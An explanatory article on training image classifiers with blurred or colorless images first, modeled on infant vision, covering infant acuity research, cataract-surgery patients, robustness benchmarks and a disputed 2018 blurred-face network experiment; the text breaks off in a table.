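# Can training modeled on infant vision make AI systems more robust?

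## How infant vision develops and how machine vision fails

In infant-inspired training, an artificial vision system learns first from degraded images (blurred, faint or nearly colorless) and only later from clear ones. This order copies human development, since newborns see very little detail and their sight sharpens over months and years. Since 2018 a group of vision scientists, many of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that this early limitation is also useful. While fine detail is missing, the visual system has to work with large-scale structure such as overall shape, and what it learns then may keep recognition reliable later, when an image is noisy, dim or partly hidden.

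Artificial networks, by contrast, normally train on sharp, full-color photographs from the first step. They classify similar photographs about as well as people do, but many fail on damaged or unusual images that people handle easily. Several research groups have therefore modeled the early training of networks on infant vision to see whether this makes the failures rarer.

### What a newborn can see

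Babies cannot read an eye chart, so researchers measure their visual acuity, the finest detail an eye can resolve, using their preference for looking at patterns. An experimenter shows a plain gray patch beside black-and-white stripes, then makes the stripes finer until the baby stops favoring them. The psychologist Daphne Maurer reports in *Visual Development* that newborns need stripes about 40 times larger than the finest an adult can see. That puts their acuity near 20/800, meaning they see at 20 feet what a normal adult sees at 800. Acuity improves about eightfold in six months, to roughly 20/100, then slowly approaches the adult level over another six or seven years.

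Contrast sensitivity, the ability to detect faint differences between light and dark, varies with the fineness of the pattern. Newborns can make out large stripes, but only at more than 100 times the contrast an adult needs. Maurer infers that a young infant looking at a face can see the eyes and hairline but not the nose. At three months, sensitivity is still 50 times below the adult level, according to figures in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*. Researchers disagree about when sensitivity stops improving. Maurer says it becomes adult-like at around age 7, while the review *Postnatal Development of Visual Cortical Function in the Mammalian Brain* gives a range of 8 to 19 years. *Development of the spatial contrast sensitivity function (CSF) during childhood* finds no consensus on whether it develops in later childhood.

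Color vision also starts poor but matures sooner. *Systematic measurement of human neonatal color vision* (1994) describes a test of 36 newborns with colored patches on gray backgrounds. The experimenters varied the brightness of the gray so that babies could not detect the patches by brightness alone. About 74% of the newborns could tell red from every gray, compared with 36% for green, 25% for yellow and 14% for blue. By four to six months, infants distinguish hues much as adults do. A training schedule that improves acuity, contrast and color at the same rate therefore doesn't match how infant vision develops.

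Newborns see poorly partly because their retinas are immature. The cones at the center of the retina, which carry fine detail in adults, are short, wide and far apart at birth, and Maurer cites an estimate that they transmit light 350 times less efficiently than adult cones. Computer models of the immature retina account for much, but not all, of the newborn's poor acuity and contrast sensitivity. Maurer attributes the rest to the pathway from the retina to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive visual signals. Research on monkeys suggests that the limits lie later in the visual pathway. Kiorpes and Movshon (2013) conclude that the monkey retina sets no important limit on early vision, and that changes in the primary visual cortex and the relay station before it are too small to explain how behavior improves.

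Blurring pictures to imitate infant vision removes detail before any learned processing begins, much as an immature retina would. If the infant retina instead passes on detail that later brain areas cannot yet use, a closer imitation would restrict the inner stages of the network and leave its images sharp. Blurring also leaves out other limits that Maurer describes. Newborns turn toward a flashing light only within about 30 degrees of center, while adults detect one past 100 degrees, and infants' two eyes work independently for the first few months.

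Infants can sort what they see despite poor sight. Henry's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old* reports that, for the study *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, researchers scanned the brains of 130 two-month-olds while showing them pictures from 12 categories, and scanned 65 of them again at nine months. The researchers could predict a picture's category from activity in the two-month-olds' visual pathway, so coarse input is enough to begin forming categories. The study does not show whether coarse input is better than sharp input for this purpose, and researchers cannot ethically raise babies with adult acuity to find out.

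### How an image classifier learns

A computer stores a color image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. An image classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each category, then outputs the category with the highest score.

Most networks in this field are convolutional, meaning they process images with filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. In the first layer of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Then it slides the filter along and repeats the calculation. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge or a green-to-red border. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, so their units respond to larger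 and more complicated patterns. A unit's receptive field, a term from neuroscience, is the part of the image, and the pattern within it, that the unit responds to.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The network processes a batch of labeled photographs, and a formula measures how far its scores are from the correct labels. The training program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes before moving on to the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. A common training set is ImageNet, with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a run may last from a couple of epochs to a couple of hundred.

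This training procedure does not favor the cues that people use. A model can learn any pattern that lowers its error on the training photographs, and the texture of an elephant's skin may identify an elephant as well as its outline does. Degrading the images changes which patterns are available. To imitate poor acuity, experimenters usually replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, with weights that follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. The blur level, σ, is the width of that curve in pixels. A larger σ removes more fine detail, including texture, and leaves broad outlines.

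### Measuring the failures

Out-of-distribution robustness is how well accuracy holds on images unlike those used in training. The usual test is ImageNet-C, a set of damaged ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption (such as noise, fog, motion blur and heavy file compression), each at five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages over all of them:

mCE = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s E(c, s)

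Here E(c, s) is the share of images that the network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. Some papers report the plain average. Others first divide the network's error on each corruption by that of a reference network, usually AlexNet. If a network gets 60% of the snowy images wrong and the reference network gets 80% wrong, the plain score for snow is 60 and the normalized score is 75. Figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable. Four of the 15 corruptions are forms of blur, and a network trained on blurred images has already been exposed to similar damage, so a gain on those four is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar damage.

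An adversarial attack is a small change to an image, computed to make a model err. The attacker typically uses the same calculus as training, but to find the pixel changes that raise the error fastest. The symbol ε stands for the largest change allowed. Under one common rule, ε = 8/255 lets each color value shift by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person may not notice. An attack is tailored to the network's weaknesses, unlike the fog and noise in ImageNet-C, so a network can do well on that benchmark and still fail under a modest attack.

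Researchers measure a network's shape bias using images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Suppose a network classifies 200 such images and names the shape category 60 times, the texture category 90 times and something else 50 times. Its shape bias is 60 / (60 + 90) = 0.40. Because the calculation leaves out the other answers, a network that named the shape 30 times, the texture twice and something else 168 times would score 0.94 while recognizing very little.

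Adults have a shape bias of about 0.96, while conventional networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4, according to figures collected in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025). A high shape bias makes a network more like a person in one respect, but it does not guarantee accuracy on damaged images, which researchers have to measure separately.

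### Children against networks

If robustness simply builds up with exposure, young children should have much less of it than adults. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15, nine adults and five networks. The human participants saw a picture of one of 16 familiar kinds of object for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then pointed to one of 16 icons. One experiment turned up to 35% of the picture's pixels black or white at random. Another used software to distort the picture's local structure by increasing amounts.

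The 4- to 6-year-olds made more mistakes than adults even on undamaged pictures, mostly because they struggled with certain categories. For example, they recognized 36% of the clean clock images, while adults recognized 97%. But as the damage increased, they lost about as much accuracy as adults did, relative to each group's clean scores. The children also outperformed the two networks trained only on ImageNet. Networks trained on much larger sets of 14 million to 3.6 billion images matched and sometimes exceeded human accuracy.

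Accuracy on distorted pictures, then, no longer separates people from the best networks, but the amount of data behind it differs. Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a child takes in by multiplying waking time by the rate at which the eyes settle on a new point, about 2.6 times a second at ages 4 to 6. Even if every glance counts as a new image, 13- to 15-year-olds had taken in about 779 million. The network closest to them on this count had processed 7.2 billion. The researchers stress that these numbers are rough, and the comparison also depends on what one counts. By one reckoning, a network with 14 million training images needed no more data than a child of six or seven.

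The children also approached the task differently from the networks. Shape bias was at least 0.88 at every age. People of different ages tended to fail on the same distorted pictures. Their average agreement was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.13 between people and networks.

A second research group used sparser pictures and shorter exposures. In *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) showed 128 children aged 3 to 5 outline drawings for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with masking patterns before and after. Some outlines were complete, some had distorted contours and some had gaps. The children then chose between two objects, so chance was 50%. Four- and five-year-olds beat chance in every condition at every duration. Three-year-olds did so at every duration with complete outlines, but only at 200 milliseconds with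 distorted contours and 250 with gaps.

The networks rarely matched the 4- and 5-year-olds, and they matched the youngest children mainly on the fastest or hardest trials. They did better with recurrent connections, which feed a network's later signals back into its processing, and with more varied training images. The full study appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2025. Temple University (2025), where Ayzenberg now works, reported that the only models to beat the children had more visual experience than a human could ever have, which agrees with Huber's qualification.

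Children's vision differs from adults' in some ways. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* describes an experiment with photographs reduced to pure black and white, which are very hard to make out. Once adults have seen the original photograph, they cannot help recognizing the object in the reduced version. Seeing the original did not help children younger than about 7 to 9, and the best of three networks behaved much like 4- to 5-year-olds. This fits with Huber's results if resistance to noise develops early and the use of prior knowledge develops late. Blurry vision in infancy also does not make people immune to blur. In Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, a project comparing toddlers with machines, toddlers recognized silhouettes about as well as photographs but did worse with blurred images.

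The youngest participants in these experiments were years past the very poor sight of infancy. The results show that human robustness develops early and with comparatively little data, but not why. Huber and colleagues suggest that children get better data (continuous, first-person and combined with touch and sound), that evolution has built useful assumptions into the brain, or that dreaming and imagination supply extra practice. Early blur is another possible explanation, and the data from children don't distinguish among these explanations.

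### The adaptive initial degradation hypothesis

The idea that immaturity can help a learner predates its application to blur. In 1982 the psychologists Gerald Turkewitz and Patricia Kenny proposed that limited senses early in life give the developing brain a simpler world to organize. Elissa Newport argued in 1990 that children learn languages better than adults partly because they take in smaller pieces at a time, an idea known as "less is more". In 1993 Jeffrey Elman reported that a small neural network could learn a grammar with nested clauses only if it began with simple sentences or with a short memory that grew, an approach he called "starting small". Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later found that similar networks could learn without the simple start, so researchers have long disagreed about whether order matters.

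In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (2018), Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues applied the idea to vision. Children treated for cataracts present at birth later have trouble judging how the features of a face fit together, and the researchers suggested that this is because the children's acuity is too high when they begin to see, compared with a newborn's. The National Eye Institute, which funded the work, called this the "initial impoverishment benefit hypothesis". It has since been called the adaptive initial degradation hypothesis, and Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues apply it to several lines of work on blur and color in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025).

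Under the proposed mechanism, a learner trained on heavily blurred images has to combine signals from a wide area to tell objects apart, because a small patch carries almost no information. Its filters therefore come to respond to broad patterns. If those filters survive once the images become sharp, the learner continues to use broad patterns alongside fine ones, and can rely on them when the fine ones are missing or misleading. *From Degraded Inputs to Robust Sensory Cognition* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2025) extends the claim to hearing, since a fetus hears the outside world muffled.

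People who discuss the hypothesis tend to conflate three claims. The first is that early degradation makes a learner more robust. The second is that poor images must come before clear ones, and that the same images in any other order would help less. The third and boldest is that early degradation explains why human vision is robust. Experiments with networks can provide direct evidence on the first two claims, at least for networks. They can't settle the third, because a method that works in a machine may have little to do with how a child's brain reaches a similar result.

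Testing the claims separately takes several training conditions.

| Condition | Images during training | Question that a comparison with staged training answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Full-quality images from the first step, with the usual random augmentations such as crops and flips | Does the whole package of degraded images and human order help? |
| Staged training | Degraded images first, then clear ones, in the order of human development | (the condition of interest) |
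| Reversed training | Clear images first, degraded ones last | Does the direction matter? |
| Shuffled control | The same degraded images as in staged training, in random order | Does order add anything when the images are the same? |
| Mixed training | Degraded and clear images interleaved throughout | Would ordinary variety do as well? |

Comparing only staged with standard training cannot show whether a benefit came from the order or from the degraded images themselves. Vogelsang and colleagues' main comparison has this limitation, because it tests 200 epochs of clear color images against 100 epochs of low-resolution gray images followed by 100 of clear color ones. Reversed training is an imperfect control because networks tend to lose earlier learning as they train on something new. A network that finishes on blurred images may do badly on sharp ones simply because it trained on them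 too long ago. A shuffled control avoids this problem by spreading every level of degradation over the whole run. Lu and colleagues included one, in which they scrambled the order of their acuity, contrast and color settings but kept the values the same.

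## Children who gained sight after cataract surgery

Some babies are born with cataracts, which are cloudy areas in the lens of the eye. A dense cataract at the center of each lens lets some light through but keeps patterns from reaching the retina. A surgeon can remove the clouded lenses, and contact lenses or artificial implants then give the child a focused image for the first time. The age at surgery varies widely, mostly for medical and economic reasons. Researchers cannot deprive babies of sight to study the effects, but these children provide a natural experiment on missing the first months or years of sight.

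### Patients treated early and patients treated late

One group of patients had surgery as infants. Daphne Maurer's laboratory at McMaster University, working with Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, has tested such patients from their first minutes of sight to their early thirties. They missed a few months of vision and then grew up seeing, so any lasting deficit can be traced to those months.

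The second group had surgery years later. Pawan Sinha, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, launched Project Prakash in 2005 to find and treat children in India with curable blindness. *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"*, an account of the project's aims, reports that it had screened over 40,000 children and operated on more than 400. Many of the children in its studies had been nearly blind until late childhood or their teens. Unlike infants, they can take a recognition test within days of first seeing clearly, but their deficits could come from the lack of sight at any stage of childhood.

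Researchers need to know that the cataracts in both groups were present at birth. Sourav, Bottari and colleagues (2020) warn in *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients* that the same length of blindness does much more lasting harm if it starts at birth than if it starts later. Medical records are often incomplete where surgery comes late, and studies have often grouped patients born with cataracts together with those who developed them later. In India, the mean age at surgery for congenital cataracts is about four years, and only a fifth of these children have surgery in their first year.

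Sourav and colleagues compared 13 people born with cataracts with 13 who developed them in childhood. Years after surgery, average acuity was about 20/80 in the congenital group and 20/27 in the childhood group. The congenital group also had a weaker early brain response to striped patterns, and the difference was consistent enough to help classify patients with uncertain histories. A study that mixes the two groups will probably underestimate the effects of blindness from birth.

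### Judging the spacing of a face

The best-known deficit concerns faces. Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001), in *Early visual experience and face processing*, tested 14 patients aged 9 to 21 who were born with dense cataracts in both eyes. The patients had no patterned vision for their first 62 to 187 days (118 on average), then at least nine years of sight before the tests.

The researchers made two sets of faces from photographs. In the spacing set, they moved the eyes and mouth slightly but didn't change their appearance. In the feature set, they swapped in different eyes and mouths. Participants saw one face for 200 milliseconds and, after a 300-millisecond gap, a second face. They then moved a joystick to answer "same" or "different". Each condition had 30 trials, and guessing would give about 50% correct.

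| Faces shown | Patients | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Upright, spacing differs | 62% | 81% |
| Upright, features differ | 80% | 79% |
| Upside down, spacing differs | 55% | 59% |
| Upside down, features differ | 78% | 80% |

The patients did as well as the controls except when they had to compare the spacing of features in upright faces. Turning those faces upside down lowered the controls' scores by 22 points and the patients' by only 7, so the patients had mostly not developed the special skill people have with upright faces.

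Poor eyesight at the time of the test doesn't easily explain this. The patients' scores did not correlate with their acuity, which ranged from 20/25 to 20/80 in the better eye, or with the length of deprivation. Two months without patterned vision appeared to do about as much damage as six, though 14 patients are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The patients also performed normally when telling geometric patterns apart by the position of an internal feature, which Le Grand and colleagues took as a sign that the deficit may be specific to faces.

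### A missed critical period or too sharp a start

Maurer's laboratory attributes the deficit to a critical period, an early stage during which missing input causes lasting harm. On this account, the visual cortex needs to see patterns in the first months to form or preserve connections it will use years later. Maurer and Lewis (2013), in *Sensitive Periods in Visual Development*, argue that the coarse, high-contrast patterns a newborn can see prepare the brain for both fine acuity and expertise with faces. Lewis and Maurer, in *Effects of Early Pattern Deprivation on Visual Development*, add that early patterns matter even for abilities that do not appear until much later, and they call the delayed deficits "sleeper effects".

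Maurer and Lewis (2001) report in *Visual acuity* that most eyes treated for cataracts in infancy reach the normal range of acuity by the first birthday, but the patients later fall behind. In a group of 13 patients aged 5 to 19, all 26 eyes had poorer acuity than normal, usually by a factor of about three, even when the deprivation had lasted only seven weeks. Repeated tests of contrast sensitivity suggest that patients fall behind because their vision stops improving early. They had stopped getting better at seeing fine stripes by age 4, while normal children continue to improve until about age 7. Some children reached 20/20, but only when deprivation had lasted less than ten days.

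Further support comes from 20 people born with a cataract in only one eye. During infancy, each eye sends most of its signals to the opposite side of the brain, so a cataract in the left eye mainly deprives the right hemisphere of input. Patients whose right hemisphere had been deprived were severely impaired at expert face processing, while those whose left hemisphere had been deprived were not. Although all of these patients had one good eye, their face processing depended on whether a particular part of the brain had received visual patterns early enough.

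Vogelsang and colleagues proposed the rival explanation in 2018, that these children's sight is too sharp when it begins. The retina matures somewhat even behind a cataract, so a child who gains sight late may skip the newborn's blurry stage, learn to rely on small, sharp details and never develop the habit of combining information across a whole face.

These explanations overlap, since Maurer's laboratory also holds that coarse early input is useful. They differ on whether the harm comes from seeing no patterns during a sensitive period or from seeing patterns that are too sharp when learning begins. The second explanation, unlike the first, predicts that patients will see better than newborns on their first day of sight.

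### What patients see on the first day

Measurements suggest that infants do not see sharply immediately after cataract surgery. In *Rapid Improvement in the Acuity of Infants After Visual Input*, Maurer, Lewis and colleagues (1999) tested 28 babies who had surgery between the ages of one week and nine months. Immediately after treatment, their acuity was no better than a newborn's. Maurer and Lewis report that the 12 babies with cataracts in both eyes took the test within ten minutes of their first focused image, and that those who had waited nine months had no better initial acuity than those who had waited a week.

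After one hour of looking around, these babies' acuity had improved to that of a normal six-week-old, with gains in 20 of 24 eyes. To check that seeing itself caused the change, the researchers patched one eye of eight babies for that hour. Only the uncovered eyes improved. A month later, the narrowest stripes the babies could see were still about twice as wide as those other infants their age could see.

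The Canadian patients therefore began with newborn-like sight, and their vision was blurrier than their peers' for at least a month. Yet Le Grand and colleagues found the face deficit in this kind of patient. A defender of the sharp-start explanation could reply that the blurry stage was too short, since an hour of sight sharpened the patients' vision as much as six weeks normally does. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than the original, and it needs an explanation of how long the blur has to last.

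The later loss of acuity also counts against the sharp-start explanation. Children who learned too much from fine detail should see it well, but these patients see it worse than other people do. Maurer and Lewis also report that after early deprivation, many cells in the monkey's primary visual cortex respond sluggishly and have abnormally large receptive fields, whereas the sharp-start explanation predicts receptive fields that are too small. The explanation might still hold for later visual areas that process faces, but the known damage in the primary visual cortex looks more like the result of missing input.

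The premise that vision starts out sharp is much more plausible for children who have surgery years after birth. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023) describes two Ethiopian boys, aged 11 and 13, with cataracts in both eyes from birth. Before surgery they could detect little more than a moving hand. Four or five days afterwards, their recorded acuity ranged from 20/120 in the worst eye to 20/20 in the best, compared with about 20/800 in a newborn. The 20/20 result is surprisingly good for someone blind since birth (years after surgery, Sourav and colleagues' congenital group averaged 20/80), and Maimon, Netzer and colleagues note that medical histories in such settings are often uncertain. Harvard Medical School describes late-treated children as having poor resolution and contrast perception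 after surgery, with better contrast sensitivity at follow-up, but sight that is poor by adult standards can still be far sharper than a newborn's.

### A direct test within Project Prakash

Project Prakash's researchers tried to test the sharp-start explanation by comparing patients with different amounts of sight before surgery. They followed 36 people born with cataracts in both eyes, who had surgery at an average age of about 12. Before surgery, one group had acuity worse than 20/850, which is below the newborn level. The other group had acuity at the newborn level or somewhat above it, and so had already lived through years of blurry vision. After surgery, the two groups had similar acuity.

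The patients took memory tests with faces, flowers and bicycles. In one, they studied eight pictures and then picked the familiar one from each of 24 pairs. In the other, they learned a face or a bicycle from three angles and then picked it from a set of three. Three or more years after surgery, the group that had begun with almost no sight had improved on flowers and bicycles but on neither face test. The group that had begun with newborn-like sight had improved on both objects and faces.

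The researchers also controlled for the patients' poor eyesight at the time of testing by giving normally sighted children goggles that reduced their acuity to 20/200, slightly worse than the patients' average of 20/178. The patients who had begun with almost no sight did about as well as the children wearing goggles on objects, but worse on faces. Blurry vision during the test therefore did not alone explain their trouble with faces.

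The sharp-start explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence that the groups differ is weak. A test of whether the two groups changed differently on faces and objects over time found no significant effect, and the researchers warned that the samples were probably too small to detect one. They then compared scores before and after surgery within each group, without correcting for multiple comparisons. A critical-period account also predicts the same result, because patients who had blurry sight before surgery had been less visually deprived. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out this account, and a larger sample would not solve the problem.

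Other cases complicate the idea of a strict critical period. *Vision Following Extended Congenital Blindness* describes S.R.D., a woman in India who was blind from birth until surgery at age 12. Twenty years later her acuity was still poor, but she was proficient at a range of complex visual tasks. She is a single case, however, and had those two decades to practice. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness*, a review of 42 studies, found that late-treated patients tend to judge color and recognize simple shapes normally but have lasting problems with acuity, contrast and large-scale motion. They may also have trouble with faces and complex objects. At a Vision Sciences Society meeting, members of the Prakash team reported that late-sighted children are also worse at grouping separate elements into a whole, which would fit a general problem with combining information across an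 image.

People born without working cones offer a further comparison. *Intact high-level visual functions in congenital rod-monochromacy* reports that these people, who have lifelong acuity of about 20/200 to 20/330 and no color vision, did about as well on high-level visual tasks as normally sighted people tested in dim light. Coarse, colorless sight from birth therefore seems to be enough to develop normal high-level vision. But these people could always see patterns and never moved on to sharp sight, so their results fit either explanation and do not show that a coarse start is better than a sharp one.

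### Recognition without color

The Prakash team extended the same reasoning to color. The tests with colored patches showed that newborns can tell few colors from gray, but a child who gains sight at age 10 starts with much more mature color vision. The researchers noticed that these children were fascinated by colors and often described objects by them, so they asked how well the children would perform without color.

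*Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2024) tested 10 late-sighted patients several months or years after surgery. According to The Hindu's *Brains that don't see in greyscale first over-rely on colours* (2024), the patients were between 8 and 26 years old and named objects such as a tree, a bus and a stack of books, first in grayscale and then in color. They recognized markedly fewer of the pictures in grayscale than in color. Removing color had "no effect at all" on normally sighted children of the same ages, according to MIT News's *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*.

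In a separate test, patients compared colored discs while the researchers adjusted the hues. Even patients tested barely two days after surgery did well, so they could perceive color well almost immediately. The researchers concluded that the late-sighted patients depended too heavily on color because they had never had to do without it, whereas a normal infant would first learn to recognize things by patterns of light and dark. Neural network simulations were consistent with this account.

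The children's results are the most direct human evidence for an effect of early color experience, but a reanalysis of the same data casts doubt on whether the patients depended on color more than the controls did.

### The reanalysis of the color experiment

In *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, Wallis and Martin (2025) observed that some of the controls were at or near 100% correct. The original researchers had subtracted each person's grayscale score from their color score and compared the differences between groups with t-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would produce. A control who scores 96% in grayscale can gain at most four points from color, while a patient who scores 65% can gain up to 35. Even if the underlying benefit of color is the same for both, the patient's gain will look larger.

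One way around this is to measure performance in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

An improvement from 50% to 55% raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.20. An improvement from 90% to 95% is also a gain of five points, but it raises the log-odds nearly four times as much, from 2.20 to 2.94. This makes sense because the second improvement removes half of the mistakes, while the first removes one in ten.

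Whether one group seems to lose more than the other can depend on the scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients' accuracy falls from 80% in color to 65% in grayscale, and controls' accuracy falls from 97% to 94%. The patients lose five times as much in percentage points (15 versus 3), but the two losses are almost the same in log-odds (0.77 versus 0.72).

Wallis and Martin applied this scale to every individual answer, scored as correct or incorrect. In simplified form, their model was:

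log-odds(correct) = b₀ + b₁ · image + b₂ · group + b₃ · (image × group) + individual differences

b₁ is the effect of color on everyone, and b₂ is the overall difference between patients and controls. The key term is the interaction, b₃, which measures whether color makes a bigger difference to one group than to the other. The last term allows skill and the benefit from color to vary from person to person.

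Wallis and Martin used a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a range of plausible values for each effect, called a prior, and updates it with the data. They tried four priors to see whether the choice changed the results. The average estimate of b₃ was between −0.093 and −0.115, close to zero, and every 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model) included zero.

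They also fitted the model without the interaction and compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. The Bayes factors for the interaction ranged from 0.030 to 0.321, meaning the data were between 3 and 33 times more probable if color helped both groups equally. Wallis and Martin describe this as moderate to very strong evidence against a group difference.

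The moderate end of that range is safer to rely on. Three of the four priors were very broad. Under the broadest, a difference of 10 in log-odds would be unremarkable, even though it would multiply someone's odds of being right by about 22,000. A model that allows for such large effects predicts any realistic result badly, so the comparison strongly favors the simpler model. The credible intervals are also wide, running from about −0.65 to 0.49 across the priors, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible. With 10 patients, the data can't show that the two groups are the same.

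Two reviewers published reports on Wallis and Martin's analysis. Both reproduced the result and got a similar one with conventional, non-Bayesian versions of the model. One of them, the statistician Henrik Singmann, also found that the group difference reappeared whenever the analysis used plain accuracy, even in models more sophisticated than a t-test. In his first report, he argued that log-odds are not automatically the better choice. Each method assumes that people vary in a bell-shaped pattern around their group's average, one in accuracy and the other in log-odds, and it isn't easy to say which assumption is right. He cited recent methodological papers that favor analyzing percentages without transforming them.

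Wallis and Martin replied that a model based on plain percentages can predict scores above 100%. They added that the simulations in one of the papers Singmann cited never ran into this ceiling, because the highest starting score was 90% and the improvement was eight points. But they accepted his main request. In an early draft, they had concluded that the patients' greater reliance on color "appears not to be robust". In the final version, which the *Journal of Robustness Reports* accepted on December 9, 2025, they say the conclusion depends on which model one finds more appropriate. Sinha and Lukas Vogelsang, two of the original researchers, supplied the data and commented on an earlier version.

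Percentages are the right measure of how many more objects a patient will fail to recognize in a black-and-white photograph than in a color one, and by that measure the patients do lose more than the controls. But the original claim was about how the patients' visual systems work, and the controls' scores are a poor baseline for that because the test was too easy to show how much color helped them. Changing the scale only partly solves this problem, because a perfect score in both conditions contains almost no information about the benefit of color on any scale. A better experiment would make the pictures harder for the controls, for instance with blur or brief exposure, until both groups recognized the color versions equally well.

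A second problem is that everyone saw the grayscale pictures first, so some of the improvement with color could be practice. The patients also had more room than the other group to improve on a second look. Wallis and Martin raised the issue of picture order in an early draft but removed it because, as Singmann noted, it did not follow from their statistics. They still regard it as an important limitation of the experiment. Showing half the participants the color pictures first would have addressed it.

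### What else differs between patients and controls

Late-sighted patients differ from other children in much more than the sharpness or color of their first images. They have gone without sight for years, during which other senses may have taken over some of the brain's visual areas. Many have also missed school. The two Ethiopian boys had two years of schooling between them, and naming pictures of objects depends partly on having seen pictures before. Age-matched controls don't account for these differences.

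Early surgery doesn't leave normal eyes either. *Altered representation of facial expressions after early visual deprivation* (Gao, Maurer and Nishimura, 2013) lists the eye problems of 10 adults who had surgery as infants. Eight had nystagmus, an involuntary eye movement that makes it hard to hold an image steady. Six had glaucoma, but drugs had kept it from damaging the retina. Acuity ranged from 20/25 to only being able to count fingers at three feet. As a group, the patients judged the similarity of facial expressions differently from controls. Their judgments also varied more from person to person than the controls' did, and differences in eyesight could explain some of that variation.

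Poor acuity could affect the color results too, if people who see little detail fall back on color. *Color is Not Important for Object Recognition, Even with Low Vision* describes an experiment in which participants looked for objects in color and grayscale scenes under various amounts of blur. Blur did not make color important for recognizing the objects. This weakens the objection, although people who experience simulated blur for an hour may not use color the way people with years of poor sight do.

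Even the age at surgery is hard to interpret, because doctors do not assign it at random. Sourav and colleagues cite evidence that each additional week of deprivation in the first three or four months reduces later acuity. But *Long-Term Visual Acuity in Young Children After Lensectomy for Congenital Cataract* (2026), a study of 117 children with cataracts in both eyes and 56 with a cataract in one, found the best acuity overall in children who had surgery after their first birthday and the worst in those who had it by four months. This is probably because surgeons operate first on the densest cataracts, while children who can safely wait have some vision before surgery.

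A sharp start and a long period without sight nearly always come together, and this is the hardest problem to remove. A child's vision can begin above the newborn level only if the visual system has matured in the meantime, and by then the child has missed the early months that a critical period would cover. Changing what patients see after surgery could separate the two. Project Prakash's researchers have raised the possibility of giving newly treated children a period of low-resolution vision first, and Priti Gupta, who leads the project's research in India, has suggested spending a few hours at a time in a room without color. If blur or grayscale after surgery improved later recognition, that would support the sharp-start explanation in a way the existing comparisons can't. Gupta told The Hindu that the idea raises ethical concerns and would need testing in animals first.

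## The 2018 blurred-face experiment and the dispute over it

Children who start with sharp vision have nearly always gone a long time without sight. Networks allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can show one network blurred faces first and another clear faces from the first step, keeping everything else the same. In 2018 Vogelsang and colleagues ran this comparison to test their sharp-start explanation. A year later, two computer scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem repeated the experiment and got matching results, but drew the opposite conclusion.

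### Training on blurred faces

The network, a variant of AlexNet, had to name the person in a photograph. The photographs came from FaceScrub, a collection of 67,596 cropped pictures of 530 people. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, followed the original setup closely. They kept the 438 people with at least 100 pictures each, converted the pictures to grayscale and set aside a tenth of them for testing. Random guessing would be right about once in 438 tries.

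Each picture was 100 pixels wide, and each filter in the first layer covered 22 × 22 pixels, four times the area of AlexNet's usual filters. Each filter therefore spanned more than a fifth of the picture's width, so it was large enough that it could develop a broad pattern.

To imitate a newborn's acuity of about 20/600, the researchers blurred the pictures at σ = 4. The effect on a pattern of stripes depends on the width of one dark-and-light cycle, λ, in pixels:

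share of contrast that survives = exp(−2π²σ² / λ²)

At σ = 4, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels (five cycles across the picture) keep 45% of their contrast. Stripes that repeat every 10 pixels keep 4%, and anything much finer disappears. Katzhendler and Weinshall match this amount of blur to a thumbnail 12 pixels wide, which holds about as much detail. They remark that people can hardly tell faces apart at this level.

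A blur of σ = 4 is roughly right for a newborn looking at a nearby face. According to *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, which draws on head-camera recordings of infants, babies under three months have faces in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour, usually within two feet. At two feet, a face six inches wide spans about 14 degrees. At the 20/800 acuity that Maurer gives for newborns, about 10 cycles fit across that face, which is close to the spatial frequency at which a blur of σ = 4 removes nearly all detail.

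The experiment compared four training schedules of 500 epochs each. The table's last column follows the summary in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida, 2023).

| Training | Epochs 1–250 | Epochs 251–500 | Faces the network recognized well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | Blurred | Clear | Clear and blurred, over a wide range |
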